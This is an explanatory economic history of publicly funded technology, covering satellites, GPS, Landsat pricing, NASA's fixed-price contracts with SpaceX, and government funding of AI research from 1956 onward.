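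When the United States decided in 2017 to return to the Moon, NASA could not order another Saturn V. Dreier estimates that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, which NASA plans for 2028, while Apollo had cost $290 billion by the same point. Artemis can use Apollo's buildings and a commercial space industry that works for fixed prices, neither of which existed in 1961.

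## Communications satellites, GPS and Landsat

While NASA was paying for every part of Apollo, AT&T was ready to spend its own money on satellites. John Pierce of AT&T's Bell Laboratories had worked out the commercial case for a communications satellite by 1955, two years before the first satellite was launched. He estimated that one could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable, then under construction, would carry 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million. At the cable's cost per call, a satellite would be worth roughly a billion dollars.

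In 1960 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental satellite, as a first step towards a working system. The government had no policy for such a request, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a short history on NASA's website. AT&T could pay for a satellite, but only the government had the rockets to launch it. By the middle of 1961 NASA had agreed to launch AT&T's Telstar and charge the company for it, and was paying for two other designs itself. RCA won a competition to build Relay, which, like Telstar, would orbit a few thousand miles up. Hughes Aircraft received a contract without competition to build Syncom, which would orbit at about 22,300 miles.

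A satellite at Syncom's height takes a day to orbit the Earth, so above the equator it appears stationary from the ground. An antenna can stay pointed at one spot in the sky, and three satellites can cover most of the world. Telstar, which reached orbit in July 1962 and relayed live television across the Atlantic, was in view of both shores for only a few minutes at a time. Continuous service at Telstar's lower height would have needed dozens of satellites. The drawback of the higher orbit is that a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down.

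### Three proposals for ownership

President Kennedy's policy statement of July 1961 favoured private ownership, with conditions. Edward Welsh, who drafted it, recalled in an interview for Comsat History that officials had already discussed government and private ownership in much the same terms as the Senate did later.

Senator Robert Kerr proposed that the telephone and telegraph companies jointly own the satellite system. AT&T was by far the largest of them and would have controlled it. It had the engineers and the customers, and taxpayers would have paid little more. But AT&T also owned cables, so it had a reason to hold back satellites as a cheaper substitute, as IBM had with the relational database. Senator Estes Kefauver and his allies wanted a public corporation because, they argued, taxpayers had already paid for the rockets and much of the research. The administration proposed a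 private monopoly under government regulation, with shares for both the carriers and the public.

Supporters of public ownership filibustered the administration's bill until August 1962, when the Senate voted to cut off a debate for the first time since 1927. The resulting Communications Satellite Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. The carriers could hold up to half its stock, and U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* required the Federal Communications Commission to spread those shares among them as widely as possible. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

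Comsat's first share offering raised $200 million (Via Satellite, 2017). AT&T bought more than a quarter of the stock and became Comsat's largest shareholder. It was also Comsat's main customer and, through its undersea cables, its chief competitor. Even so, Comsat turned down a medium-orbit design that AT&T and RCA offered together and ordered a Syncom-type satellite from Hughes, partly because it cost less. Comsat launched the satellite as Early Bird in April 1965. Whalen writes that it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at about a tenth of the price. NASA's contract with Hughes probably mattered more to Comsat's choice than the limits on share ownership, because without it Comsat would have had no proven alternative to AT&T's design.

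NASA also helped as a customer, since much of the early traffic was its own. Other countries joined through Intelsat, an organisation formed in 1964 that took over ownership of the satellites. The price of an international call eventually fell from more than $10 a minute to less than $1.

The rules allowed Comsat to sell circuits only to other carriers, making it a "carrier's carrier", according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. A television network that wanted pictures from Paris had to buy the circuit from one of those carriers. By 1999 Comsat had rivals, and a U.S. Senate report recommended repealing the special rules on its ownership because they restricted only Comsat's access to capital.

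### Competing satellites at home

Congress had designed Comsat for international traffic, and it was unclear who could run satellites for traffic within the United States. The broadcaster ABC proposed a system for distributing television in 1965. The commission opened an inquiry in March 1966 and took more than six years to finish it. The technology was ready well before the inquiry ended. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and RCA rented circuits on it while it waited to launch its own.

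In June 1972 the FCC decided to admit every qualified applicant. It called it "unwise" to pick one system or to choose among applicants in comparative hearings, and rejected a staff proposal to make companies with similar technology combine (FCC, 1972). Applicants still had to show that they had the money and skill. The commission also barred AT&T from using satellites for competitive private-line services during its first three years of operation, to give newcomers time to find customers. Three commissioners, including the chairman, dissented.

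Western Union launched Westar I, the first American domestic satellite, in April 1974. Time reported that it could carry twelve colour television programmes or up to 14,000 calls, at bargain rates. RCA followed in December 1975, and AT&T and Comsat together in 1976. By the end of that year, 120 transponders were available over the country, each able to relay one television channel or 1,500 telephone channels.

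Television companies gained most. On AT&T's ground network, a programme supplier had to pay for a route to each city. A satellite's signal reaches every dish beneath it, so a channel costs the same to transmit to ten cable systems or to a thousand. Film channels and Ted Turner's Atlanta station spread to cable systems across the country. Ground stations also got cheaper, from as much as $10 million for an early one to about $30,000 for an ordinary one by 1990.

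*Domestic Communications Satellites*, an article in Radical Software, a video magazine of the time, objected that the country's largest communications and aerospace firms would own the satellites with almost no regulation. It was largely right about ownership, as six companies ran all 36 satellites serving the United States some twenty years later. Competition among these few owners still opened television distribution to many more programme suppliers.

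### GPS and the degraded signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) had no private investors. The Defense Department started it in 1973 to guide ships, aircraft and weapons, and spent roughly $10 billion before declaring it fully operational in 1995. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can turn the delay in a signal into a distance. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect, but it is usually a cheap one, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out its clock error along with its latitude, longitude and height.

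GPS receivers only pick up signals, so an additional user costs the system nothing and doesn't reduce service for others. By Arrow's reasoning about information, access should therefore be free. Officials decided on free access for a different reason. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of GPS.

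The armed forces did not want enemies to benefit from the system's full accuracy, so GPS satellites carried an encrypted signal for the military and an open one for everyone else. From 1990 the Defense Department added small, changing errors to the open signal, mostly by making the satellites' clocks appear slightly wrong. A clock error of one ten-millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 30 metres. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, which matters little to a ship in mid-ocean but can place a car on the wrong street.

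Engineers soon found a way round the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal. The position of a receiver at a surveyed point is already known, so the receiver can calculate the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction to receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for shipping, so one part of the government was paying to remove an error that another part was adding. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and typical civilian errors fell at once to 10 or 20 metres, with no change to the satellites or their budget.

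The best-known valuation of GPS is RTI International's *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019), which a US government standards agency commissioned. RTI estimated that GPS had brought ten private industries in the United States $1.4 trillion in benefits since 1984. It compared what happened with what its economists thought would have happened without GPS. For example, if a survey took ten hours with older instruments and takes four with GPS, but improved versions of the older instruments would by now have cut it to seven, the method credits GPS with saving three hours rather than six.

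The total therefore depends on a judgement about what would have been invented without GPS. *RNTF Commentary*, from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, found it odd that RTI called the system transformative while assuming that alternatives such as Loran, a ground-based radio navigation system, would have kept improving. The two positions are compatible. RTI International's *New Report Reveals Economic Benefits from Private Sector Use of GPS* says that about 90 per cent of the benefit came after 2010, or around half a billion dollars a day. The Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS* reports that RTI also put the cost of losing GPS for a month at $1 billion a day. Sudden loss costs more because the improved alternatives that RTI assumed do not exist, and the United States switched off its own Loran stations in 2010.

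### Landsat's changing price

Landsat is a series of satellites that has photographed the Earth's land surface since NASA launched the first one in 1972. The government paid for the satellites throughout, but the price of the images rose more than a hundredfold before they became free.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps the archive, and its director, William Pecora, had argued in 1969 that the data should be free. The government charged anyway, mainly to cover processing, as NASA's *Open Data* explains. By 1979 an image on computer tape cost $200. Sales brought in about $3 million a year, far less than the satellites cost. Officials predicted that revenue could reach $140 million by 2000 if they multiplied prices by five and sales still grew by 10 per cent a year.

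In 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialise the Landsat programme, and a private company, EOSAT, took over its operation the next year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that the contract gave EOSAT the right to set prices. Rocchio and Davis (2006) write that the company raised them from $650 to $4,400 an image and restricted copying, and that many users moved to free but much coarser pictures from weather satellites. EOSAT also had no reason to photograph places for which it had no buyer, so many observations from those years are permanently missing.

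In a 1992 law, Congress concluded that high prices had held back scientists' use of Landsat images. The government took the programme back in stages, cut the price to $600 a scene when Landsat 7 started operating in 1999, and began releasing the archive for free in 2008. The figures below come from USGS's *Annual Landsat Data Distribution with Cost per Scene from 1972 to 2007*, Rocchio and Davis, and *Opening the archive* by Wulder and colleagues (2012).

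| Period | Terms | Price per image | Images supplied in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Government sale | $20 | About 250,000, including photographic film |
| From 1985 | Commercial sale by EOSAT | $650, rising to $4,400 | Demand fell sharply |
| 2001 | Government sale | $600 | About 25,000 |
| 2010 | Free download | Nothing | About 2.5 million |

Wulder and colleagues call the 2001 figure the highest before free access, so they presumably left out film. Price was only part of the reason for the hundredfold rise between 2001 and 2010. Internet connections and computers had also improved, and people download free images that they might never use. Still, according to USGS, the number of images customers obtained rose from 53 a day to 5,775 when the charge ended.

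The fees had raised little, only $15 million in 2001 even if every buyer paid $600. Barbara Ryan, the USGS official who pushed for free access, found that most of the buyers were federal agencies, or universities and contractors spending federal money. "We were just taking money from one pocket and putting it into another," she told USGS. A USGS study in 2017 estimated that the images provided $3.45 billion in annual benefits worldwide, including $2.06 billion in the United States. Government advisers later considered bringing back fees, but concluded that they would cost more than they were worth.

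### Who gained from the images

Abhishek Nagaraj, an economist now at Berkeley, used gaps in Landsat's coverage to study who benefits from public data. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015) examines gold exploration. Geologists wanted Landsat images because they showed long faults in the rock, along which gold often lies, that were hard to see from the ground. The images cost only $10 to $50 in the 1970s, so the paper looks at what happened when a region had a usable image at all. NASA meant to photograph everywhere, but tape recorders on the satellites failed and clouds hid the ground, so some places waited years for a clear image.

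He divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each about 115 miles square, and matched them to 740 significant gold discoveries made between 1950 and 1990. He compared the change in discoveries after a block got its first images with the change over the same years in blocks that had no images yet. Discoveries nearly doubled in the mapped blocks. The share made by "juniors", small firms that have no income from mines and sell stock to pay for exploration, rose from about one in ten to one in four. Large companies could already afford to survey from aircraft, so a public map gave them less new information.

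Several checks support Nagaraj's finding that Landsat images increased gold discoveries. Clouds delayed images for reasons unrelated to gold, and a test that relies on cloud cover gave an even larger effect. In heavily forested blocks, where trees hide the rock, the effect was small and could have been chance. The estimate falls by more than half if each continent is allowed its own trend over time, but it remains statistically significant. Nagaraj valued the extra gold at about $17 million per mapped block over fifteen years. This probably overstates the worldwide gain, since some firms may have moved their drilling from unmapped places to mapped ones. He could not check who had bought the images because the sales records no longer existed.

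Small mining companies' gains also depended on local law. Where property rights were weak or mining rules uncertain, the images helped only large companies.

In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied how the end of Landsat's commercial era in 1995 affected research. The price of an image fell from $4,400 to $2,500, and scientists could share images. A typical study needed six, so its image costs fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them. The researchers collected about 24,000 publications that used Landsat between 1975 and 2005 and identified the places each had studied. They compared blocks that already had many good images in 1985 with blocks that had few, because they expected cheaper access to matter more where more images were available.

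After 1995 the number of publications about the well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited ones rose about sixfold. Both started from very low levels, as the average block had only 0.15 publications a year. Most of the growth came from universities outside the world's top fifty and from authors in poorer countries. Newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 new study locations in their publications, about twice as many as established users did, and tended to work closer to home. One Chinese study used the images to map the habitat of a snail that spreads disease in Sichuan. The evidence on who gained is descriptive and weaker than the comparison behind the overall rise in publications.

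The discount was also narrower than the study suggests. According to NASA, the $2,500 price in October 1996 was for the US government and affiliated users with non-commercial purposes, while the general public still paid $4,400. Scientists abroad who did not qualify would have gained mainly from being allowed to copy a colleague's images, or from later price cuts.

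## NASA and SpaceX, public contracts that drew in private capital

EOSAT took over satellites that taxpayers had already bought. Twenty years later, NASA instead paid companies part of the cost of developing new rockets and spacecraft, let them own the vehicles, and then bought deliveries to the International Space Station.

After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. This would leave NASA without its own means of supplying the station, and Bush told the agency to look for commercial services. In 2005 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million for the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme. That would not have paid for one new transport system built in the usual way, and NASA wanted more than one, so the companies had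 to provide the rest of the money.

### Paying by the milestone

NASA and each company agreed on a list of milestones. Some were technical, such as passing a design review or flying a test mission. Others required the company to raise a certain amount of private money by a certain date. NASA paid only as the company met each milestone, and unlike Apollo's contractors, a company that overspent bore the extra cost. In return, NASA gave up its usual right to cancel for any reason. It could drop a company for missing a milestone, but not because NASA's own plans had changed.

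Hackler's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014), NASA's own history of the programme, traces the legal basis for the programme's agreements with companies to a clause in the agency's 1958 founding law that allows "other transactions" besides contracts and grants. Because NASA was not buying anything under these agreements, it had no general claim to the companies' inventions or data. The companies could also sell their services to other customers.

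NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who told its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical ability. No more than 14 civil servants ran the programme. They condensed thousands of requirements for spacecraft visiting the station into a document of about 130 pages.

In August 2006 NASA chose two companies. It offered $278 million to SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded four years earlier, and $206 million to Rocketplane Kistler, which had a partly built reusable rocket and a team that included George Mueller, a former head of the Apollo programme.

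### Why Rocketplane Kistler failed

Rocketplane Kistler met its first technical milestones but could not find enough investors. It had to raise $500 million by May 2007. A Canadian pension fund offered more than $200 million, which brought the total to $300 million, but the total rose no further. NASA extended the deadline to July and ended the agreement on 18 October 2007. Because NASA paid only as milestones were met, its loss was limited to about $39 million in 2017 dollars.

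The company blamed its trouble raising money on NASA, which had not promised to buy any flights. In April 2007 the agency had extended its contract with the Russian space agency for $719 million, and that summer its planners suggested they might order only three commercial deliveries. Investors could not see where the revenue would come from. The American mortgage crisis and limits on foreign ownership made raising money even harder.

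Later events support part of that complaint. NASA gave the leftover money to Orbital Sciences in February 2008. That December it ordered twelve cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, before either company had flown the rocket it would use. NASA's milestone payments covered part of the development cost, but the orders gave private investors a reason to pay the rest.

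SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013. The table shows who paid to develop the two systems, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, a study by the NASA cost analyst Zapata, is the source of the figures.

| Company | NASA | The company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
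| SpaceX | $396 million | $454 million | None |
| Orbital Sciences | $350 million | $590 million | $75 million from the State of Virginia, where Orbital launches |

NASA spent about $800 million in all, including the payments to Rocketplane Kistler, its management costs and $300 million that Congress added as the Shuttle's retirement approached. The two successful companies put in $1.04 billion, or about $1.30 for each dollar from NASA. They invested some of that because they expected orders from NASA, so the total overstates how much investors were willing to risk on a purely commercial market.

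Zapata also compared the cost per kilogram of cargo delivered, counting failed launches as flights that delivered nothing. A SpaceX flight cost $168 million in 2017 dollars and delivered 1,889 kilograms on average, or about $89,000 a kilogram. Orbital's figure was $135,000 and the Shuttle's $272,000. At those rates, two SpaceX flights saved more, compared with the Shuttle, than NASA had spent on developing SpaceX's system. The comparison favours SpaceX, though, because NASA had already decided to retire the Shuttle.

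### What would Falcon 9 have cost NASA?

The programme's best-known saving is on Falcon 9, the rocket that carries Dragon. In late 2010 NASA staff entered the rocket's weight and technical details into a model that the agency and the Air Force use to predict costs, and ran it once for a traditional NASA project and once for a more commercial one. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the results, along with revised estimates made after staff visited SpaceX.

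| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional | $3,977 million | Development and one rocket, with a contractor's fee, programme support and contingency |
| First estimate, commercial | $1,695 million | The same items |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus | $1,383 million | Development and two test rockets, with fee, support and contingency |
| Revised estimate, fixed price | $443 million | Development and two test rockets, without fee, support or contingency |
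| SpaceX's stated cost | About $300 million | Development of Falcon 9, without the $90 million spent on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1 |

NASA's estimates are in 2010 dollars. The detailed table behind the $1,695 million figure adds up to $1,659 million, so someone probably swapped two digits.

SpaceX's cost advantage was smaller than the thirteenfold gap between the first figure and the last. Falcon 9 drew on Falcon 1, so it is fairer to count spending on both, a total of $390 million that NASA verified. The first estimates also rested on faulty inputs. Some of the rocket's structure had been entered in the model as electronics, and staff had not known how much SpaceX was reusing from Falcon 1 or buying off the shelf. The revised cost-plus estimate is the closest to a corrected traditional figure, because it assumes close oversight, changing requirements and a less efficient team. It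 is about three and a half times what SpaceX spent on the two rockets.

Kim and Mangiuca (2026), in *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships*, a report for the commercial space industry's trade association, cite NASA's two revised estimates as showing that a cost-plus rocket could cost about three times as much as a fixed-price one. But $483 million of the $940 million gap is the fee, support and contingency that NASA left out of the fixed-price figure. The other $457 million comes from the NASA staff's assumptions that a fixed-price team would be leaner and its requirements more stable. Those assumptions are plausible, but the result is not evidence for them because they were inputs to the model. The staff also knew SpaceX's actual costs by then, which makes the close match between those costs and the $443 million fixed-price estimate less impressive.

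NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX's costs were so low. SpaceX attributed them to a small workforce, few layers of management and doing most of the work in-house. It estimated that subcontractors' overheads and profits multiplied the cost of a job by three to five. NASA's engineers had also given the company years of advice, whose monetary value Hackler could not estimate.

### The crew programme

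NASA next used fixed prices for a harder task, carrying astronauts. In 2014 it awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion. Each covered development, test flights and up to six regular missions. Boeing was by far the more experienced company, and NASA might well have chosen it if it had picked only one contractor.

SpaceX first flew astronauts to the station in 2020, and Dragon had carried 78 people by the spring of 2026. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed test in 2019 because its clock was set wrong, and succeeded in 2022. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the station, but thrusters failed and helium leaked on the way. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a Dragon in March 2025. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's order from six missions to four and made the next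 one a cargo flight.

The fixed price mostly protected taxpayers. Boeing has absorbed losses of about $2 billion that a cost-plus contract would have passed to NASA. But in 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the original prices to avoid a gap in flights. Fixed prices also did not get a second capsule into service. Kim and Mangiuca think such contracts work best when requirements are clear and stable, and warn that some agencies have signed fixed-price contracts and then managed them like cost-plus ones. The companies the association represents would benefit from lighter supervision, but Starliner's history suggests that a fixed price cannot make up for immature engineering.

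### Lower prices and one dominant supplier

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 a kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch, 85 per cent below the historical average of $18,500. The figure assumes a full load, about 23 tonnes if SpaceX does not recover the booster, which implies a launch price of about $62 million. At that price, launching a five-tonne satellite would cost $12,400 a kilogram, still a third less than the historical average.

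SpaceX then learned to land and reuse its boosters, and its launch rate rose far above anyone else's. It launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, about 85 per cent of American orbital launches and nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) puts SpaceX's share of the world's payload by weight at 81 per cent.

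These shares overstate how much of the launch market for other customers SpaceX holds, because SpaceX is its own biggest customer. According to longyield's investment newsletter *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*, 123 of the 165 launches carried satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service. That leaves 42 for everyone else. Other American companies made about 29 launches, so SpaceX made roughly 60 per cent of the American launches that did not carry Starlink satellites.

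SpaceX's position with the US government is much stronger. In 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 larger national-security missions and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. One of those five carried a Cygnus, the spacecraft that NASA had paid Orbital to develop as an alternative. Orbital's successor, Northrop Grumman, has had to buy Falcon 9 launches because its own rocket relied on Russian engines and a Ukrainian-built first stage. NASA still has two cargo spacecraft, but both now launch on Falcon 9.

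SpaceX's rivals are trying to catch up, and several are building reusable rockets, according to Mogg's *These Rival Aerospace Companies Are Competing With SpaceX* (2026). The International Business Times, in *5 Biggest Competitors Challenging SpaceX's Dominance* (2026), names Blue Origin and Rocket Lab among the growing competitors. Blue Origin first landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX first landed a booster.

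Satellite operators are currently short of launches more than of money or radio spectrum, according to Canales (2026) in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, and their schedules depend on Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is still testing. SpaceX carried 1,683 tonnes between January and mid-November 2026, about 17 per cent below its 2025 pace. Aviation Week's *New Calculus Emerges For Space Launch Economics* (2026) reports that rocket makers doubt new competition will ruin prices, and they are probably right while customers are queuing.

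### The merger and the stock listing

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, an AI company that Musk also controlled, which had bought the social network X the year before. On 12 June SpaceX sold shares to the public, raising $75 billion in the largest listing ever. The shares were offered at $135, opened at $150 (CBS News, *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026) and finished the day up 19 per cent (Ruwitch, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*, NPR, 2026). According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82 per cent of the votes after the sale. NASA had modelled itself on a venture investor in 2006 but took no shares in return for its $396 million.

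According to the prospectus, US agencies also supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025. Phillips (2026), in *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business*, gives the shares as 25.2 per cent in 2023, 24.2 per cent in 2024 and 20.9 per cent, or $3.9 billion, in 2025. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the share would probably be higher without xAI and X, because SpaceX added their past sales to its own. The AI business, which includes X, brought in $3.2 billion. If none of that came from the government, agencies supplied about 25 per cent of the rest.

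SpaceX's priorities have shifted towards AI with the merger. In 2025, 61 per cent of the group's capital expenditure went on AI. Duprey (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reveals It's Really an AI Company* that the AI business lost $6.4 billion that year, while Starlink's division earned $4.4 billion. The company lost $4.9 billion overall, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $14.6 billion, and the AI business, which also rents out data centres, had overtaken Starlink. Boucher (2026) reports in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that this was SpaceX's first profitable quarter as a public company.

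### The price of a second supplier

Phillips treats SpaceX's reliance on government revenue as a weakness, since agencies can cancel contracts at will. The government's reliance on SpaceX is at least as much of a concern. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk said that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the station. He withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX also warned investors in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over further government contracts, partly because it wants to put AI data centres in orbit.

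Keeping a second supplier costs an agency money, and how it spends that money can affect whether both suppliers survive. Rao (2025), in *Public Infrastructure Investments for Space Market Development*, gives an example with two identical companies. Each costs $1 billion a year to run and earns $0.5 billion from outside customers, and the agency has $1 billion a year to spend. If the agency gives each company a $0.5 billion grant, both just break even, and a bad year could drive one out. If it instead buys $0.25 billion of services from each and spends the other $0.5 billion on a shared facility that saves each company $0.5 billion, both make a profit of $0.25 billion. The facility helps more than the grants because the same $0.5 billion lowers both companies' costs.

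The example fits launch sites and test stands better than rockets, which are harder to share. It also depends on the companies being alike. SpaceX can spread its fixed costs over more than a hundred Starlink launches a year, and no American rival has that much work of its own.

The US Space Force pays directly for alternatives to SpaceX. In April 2025 it divided 54 planned national-security launches among three companies, giving SpaceX 28 for $5.9 billion (about $210 million each), United Launch Alliance 19 for $5.4 billion (about $280 million each) and Blue Origin 7 for $2.4 billion (about $340 million each). All 54 would have cost about $2.3 billion less at SpaceX's average price. This is only a rough measure of what the Space Force is paying to avoid depending on one company, because the missions differ in difficulty.

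## AI research under public funding, 1956 to 2012

The AI systems on which SpaceX and its rivals now spend billions of dollars grew out of research that governments mostly paid for. But the field began with private money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on what he called artificial intelligence. He applied with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Claude Shannon of AT&T's Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries, and the companies paid their own people. The National Research Council doubts that the foundation would have listened to McCarthy without Shannon, who was already famous for his theory of information.

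IBM soon lost interest in AI, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it. By then the Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, had paid for most of the work on Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic.

### Three favoured universities

ARPA greatly expanded AI research after 1962, when it set up the office that later built the ARPANET. Most of its AI money went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. MIT's Project MAC, which mainly developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI.

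ARPA's contracts with the universities worked much like block grants. The agency renewed the main ones about every three years and attached few conditions. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote Newell's recollection that his group described its plans to ARPA in general terms and, once the money arrived, "did what we thought was right with it".

ARPA's approach to funding suited a subject in which nobody knew what would work, but it depended heavily on personal ties. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, helped to develop MIT's proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found few complaints of favouritism, even from researchers without such ties. They also report critics' argument that the arrangement left other universities short of money and made it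 harder for unfamiliar ideas to be considered.

### Cuts and conditions

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American agencies then cut their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, was sceptical of AI in general and harshest about robotics. British funding then fell sharply.

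Lighthill's report also had some effect in the United States, where Congress had already limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use through the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the department kept following it, and in 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with "Defense" added to its name. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He asked of every proposal what was new in it, how anyone would measure success and what the milestones were.

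Whether this amounted to an "AI winter" depends on what one counts. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the first major one to 1974–1980, but Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* reports that the number of people in the field grew steadily through the 1970s. Roland and Shiman's figures for DARPA's computing office fit both accounts. Researchers kept their jobs but lost much of their freedom, as basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the office's spending in the early 1970s to 42 per cent in 1980 while its total budget stagnated.

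Speech recognition research lost funding under the stricter regime. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that understood 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's best system understood 1,011 words but ran 80 times slower than real time (Krzyzanowski, 2026, *Who Paid for Computing Technology?*). Nobody had settled in advance how to test the systems, so the researchers and DARPA disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA ended it.

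IBM kept working on speech recognition and hired James and Janet Baker, who had just finished their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon. The Bakers' program used probability, combining the sounds of speech with estimates of which words were likely to follow one another, while most of their colleagues were trying to program in knowledge of grammar and the speaker's intentions. In 1982 the Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which was funded partly by DARPA contracts and in 1997 sold a dictation program for ordinary computers. Today's language models also estimate which word is likely to come next, though by very different means.

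### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, the co-designer of TCP/IP, ran DARPA's computing office by 1979 and wanted to restore its budget. He proposed developing chips, computers and AI software together. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software, leading to machines that could see, speak and reason. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would want something more concrete, so he added three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Japan's announcement of a rival programme in 1981 helped to win support for the plan.

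The Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993. DARPA's accounts for the programme, which Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, add up to $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA had commissioned a history of the programme from Roland and Shiman but withdrew its support before they finished. The programme helped raise federal spending on AI from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the Defense Department supplied 95 per cent of the money for applied work.

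The driverless vehicle was the most ambitious of the three applications. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what a comparable computer could do in 1983. The manager, Clint Kelly, asked researchers what progress they could promise and raised their figures by about 20 per cent, hoping that the pressure would speed up the research. It did not, because no program could reliably interpret the camera's images, even though faster machines could process them. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

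The programme never produced machine intelligence, but some parts of it did well. The Navy used two of its planning systems. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their original goals, helped by annual tests whose rules everyone had agreed beforehand. A logistics program called DART helped plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Its admirers say that this alone repaid all of DARPA's spending on AI during the programme, though the claim is hard to check. DARPA also paid for computers with many processors working in parallel, but Thinking Machines, the company it backed most visibly, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

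Roland and Shiman blame the failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme on the difficulty of connecting its parts. Each part depended on others that did not yet exist, and DARPA's managers, who changed every few years, kept replacing one another's plans. Apollo's managers also had to fit millions of parts together, but they mostly knew how to build them.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar aim but a narrower method. The Japanese government spent a little over ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) between 1982 and 1992 on parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. Companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi lent engineers to a central laboratory. The project built working machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers were improving faster and cost less. When the project ended, the laboratory gave its software away. The United States kept its lead, although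 Roland and Shiman note that other American programmes and companies share the credit. Officials in both countries had backed programs that reasoned with rules written by people, whereas the methods behind today's AI learn from examples.

### Who paid for the four ingredients

Modern AI depended on a method for training neural networks, a community of researchers who kept working on them, large collections of labelled data, and graphics chips. The table lists the funding for each and shows the Bell Laboratories work on a separate line.

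| Ingredient | Public money | Company and charitable money | Terms for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | US Navy, National Science Foundation | System Development Foundation, Sloan Foundation | Published, with no patent |
| Networks for reading images | Postal Service data | AT&T | Published, but AT&T held a patent |
| Canadian research programme | Federal and provincial governments | Companies, foundations and individuals | Members published their results |
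| ImageNet | National Science Foundation | Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo | Free for non-commercial research |
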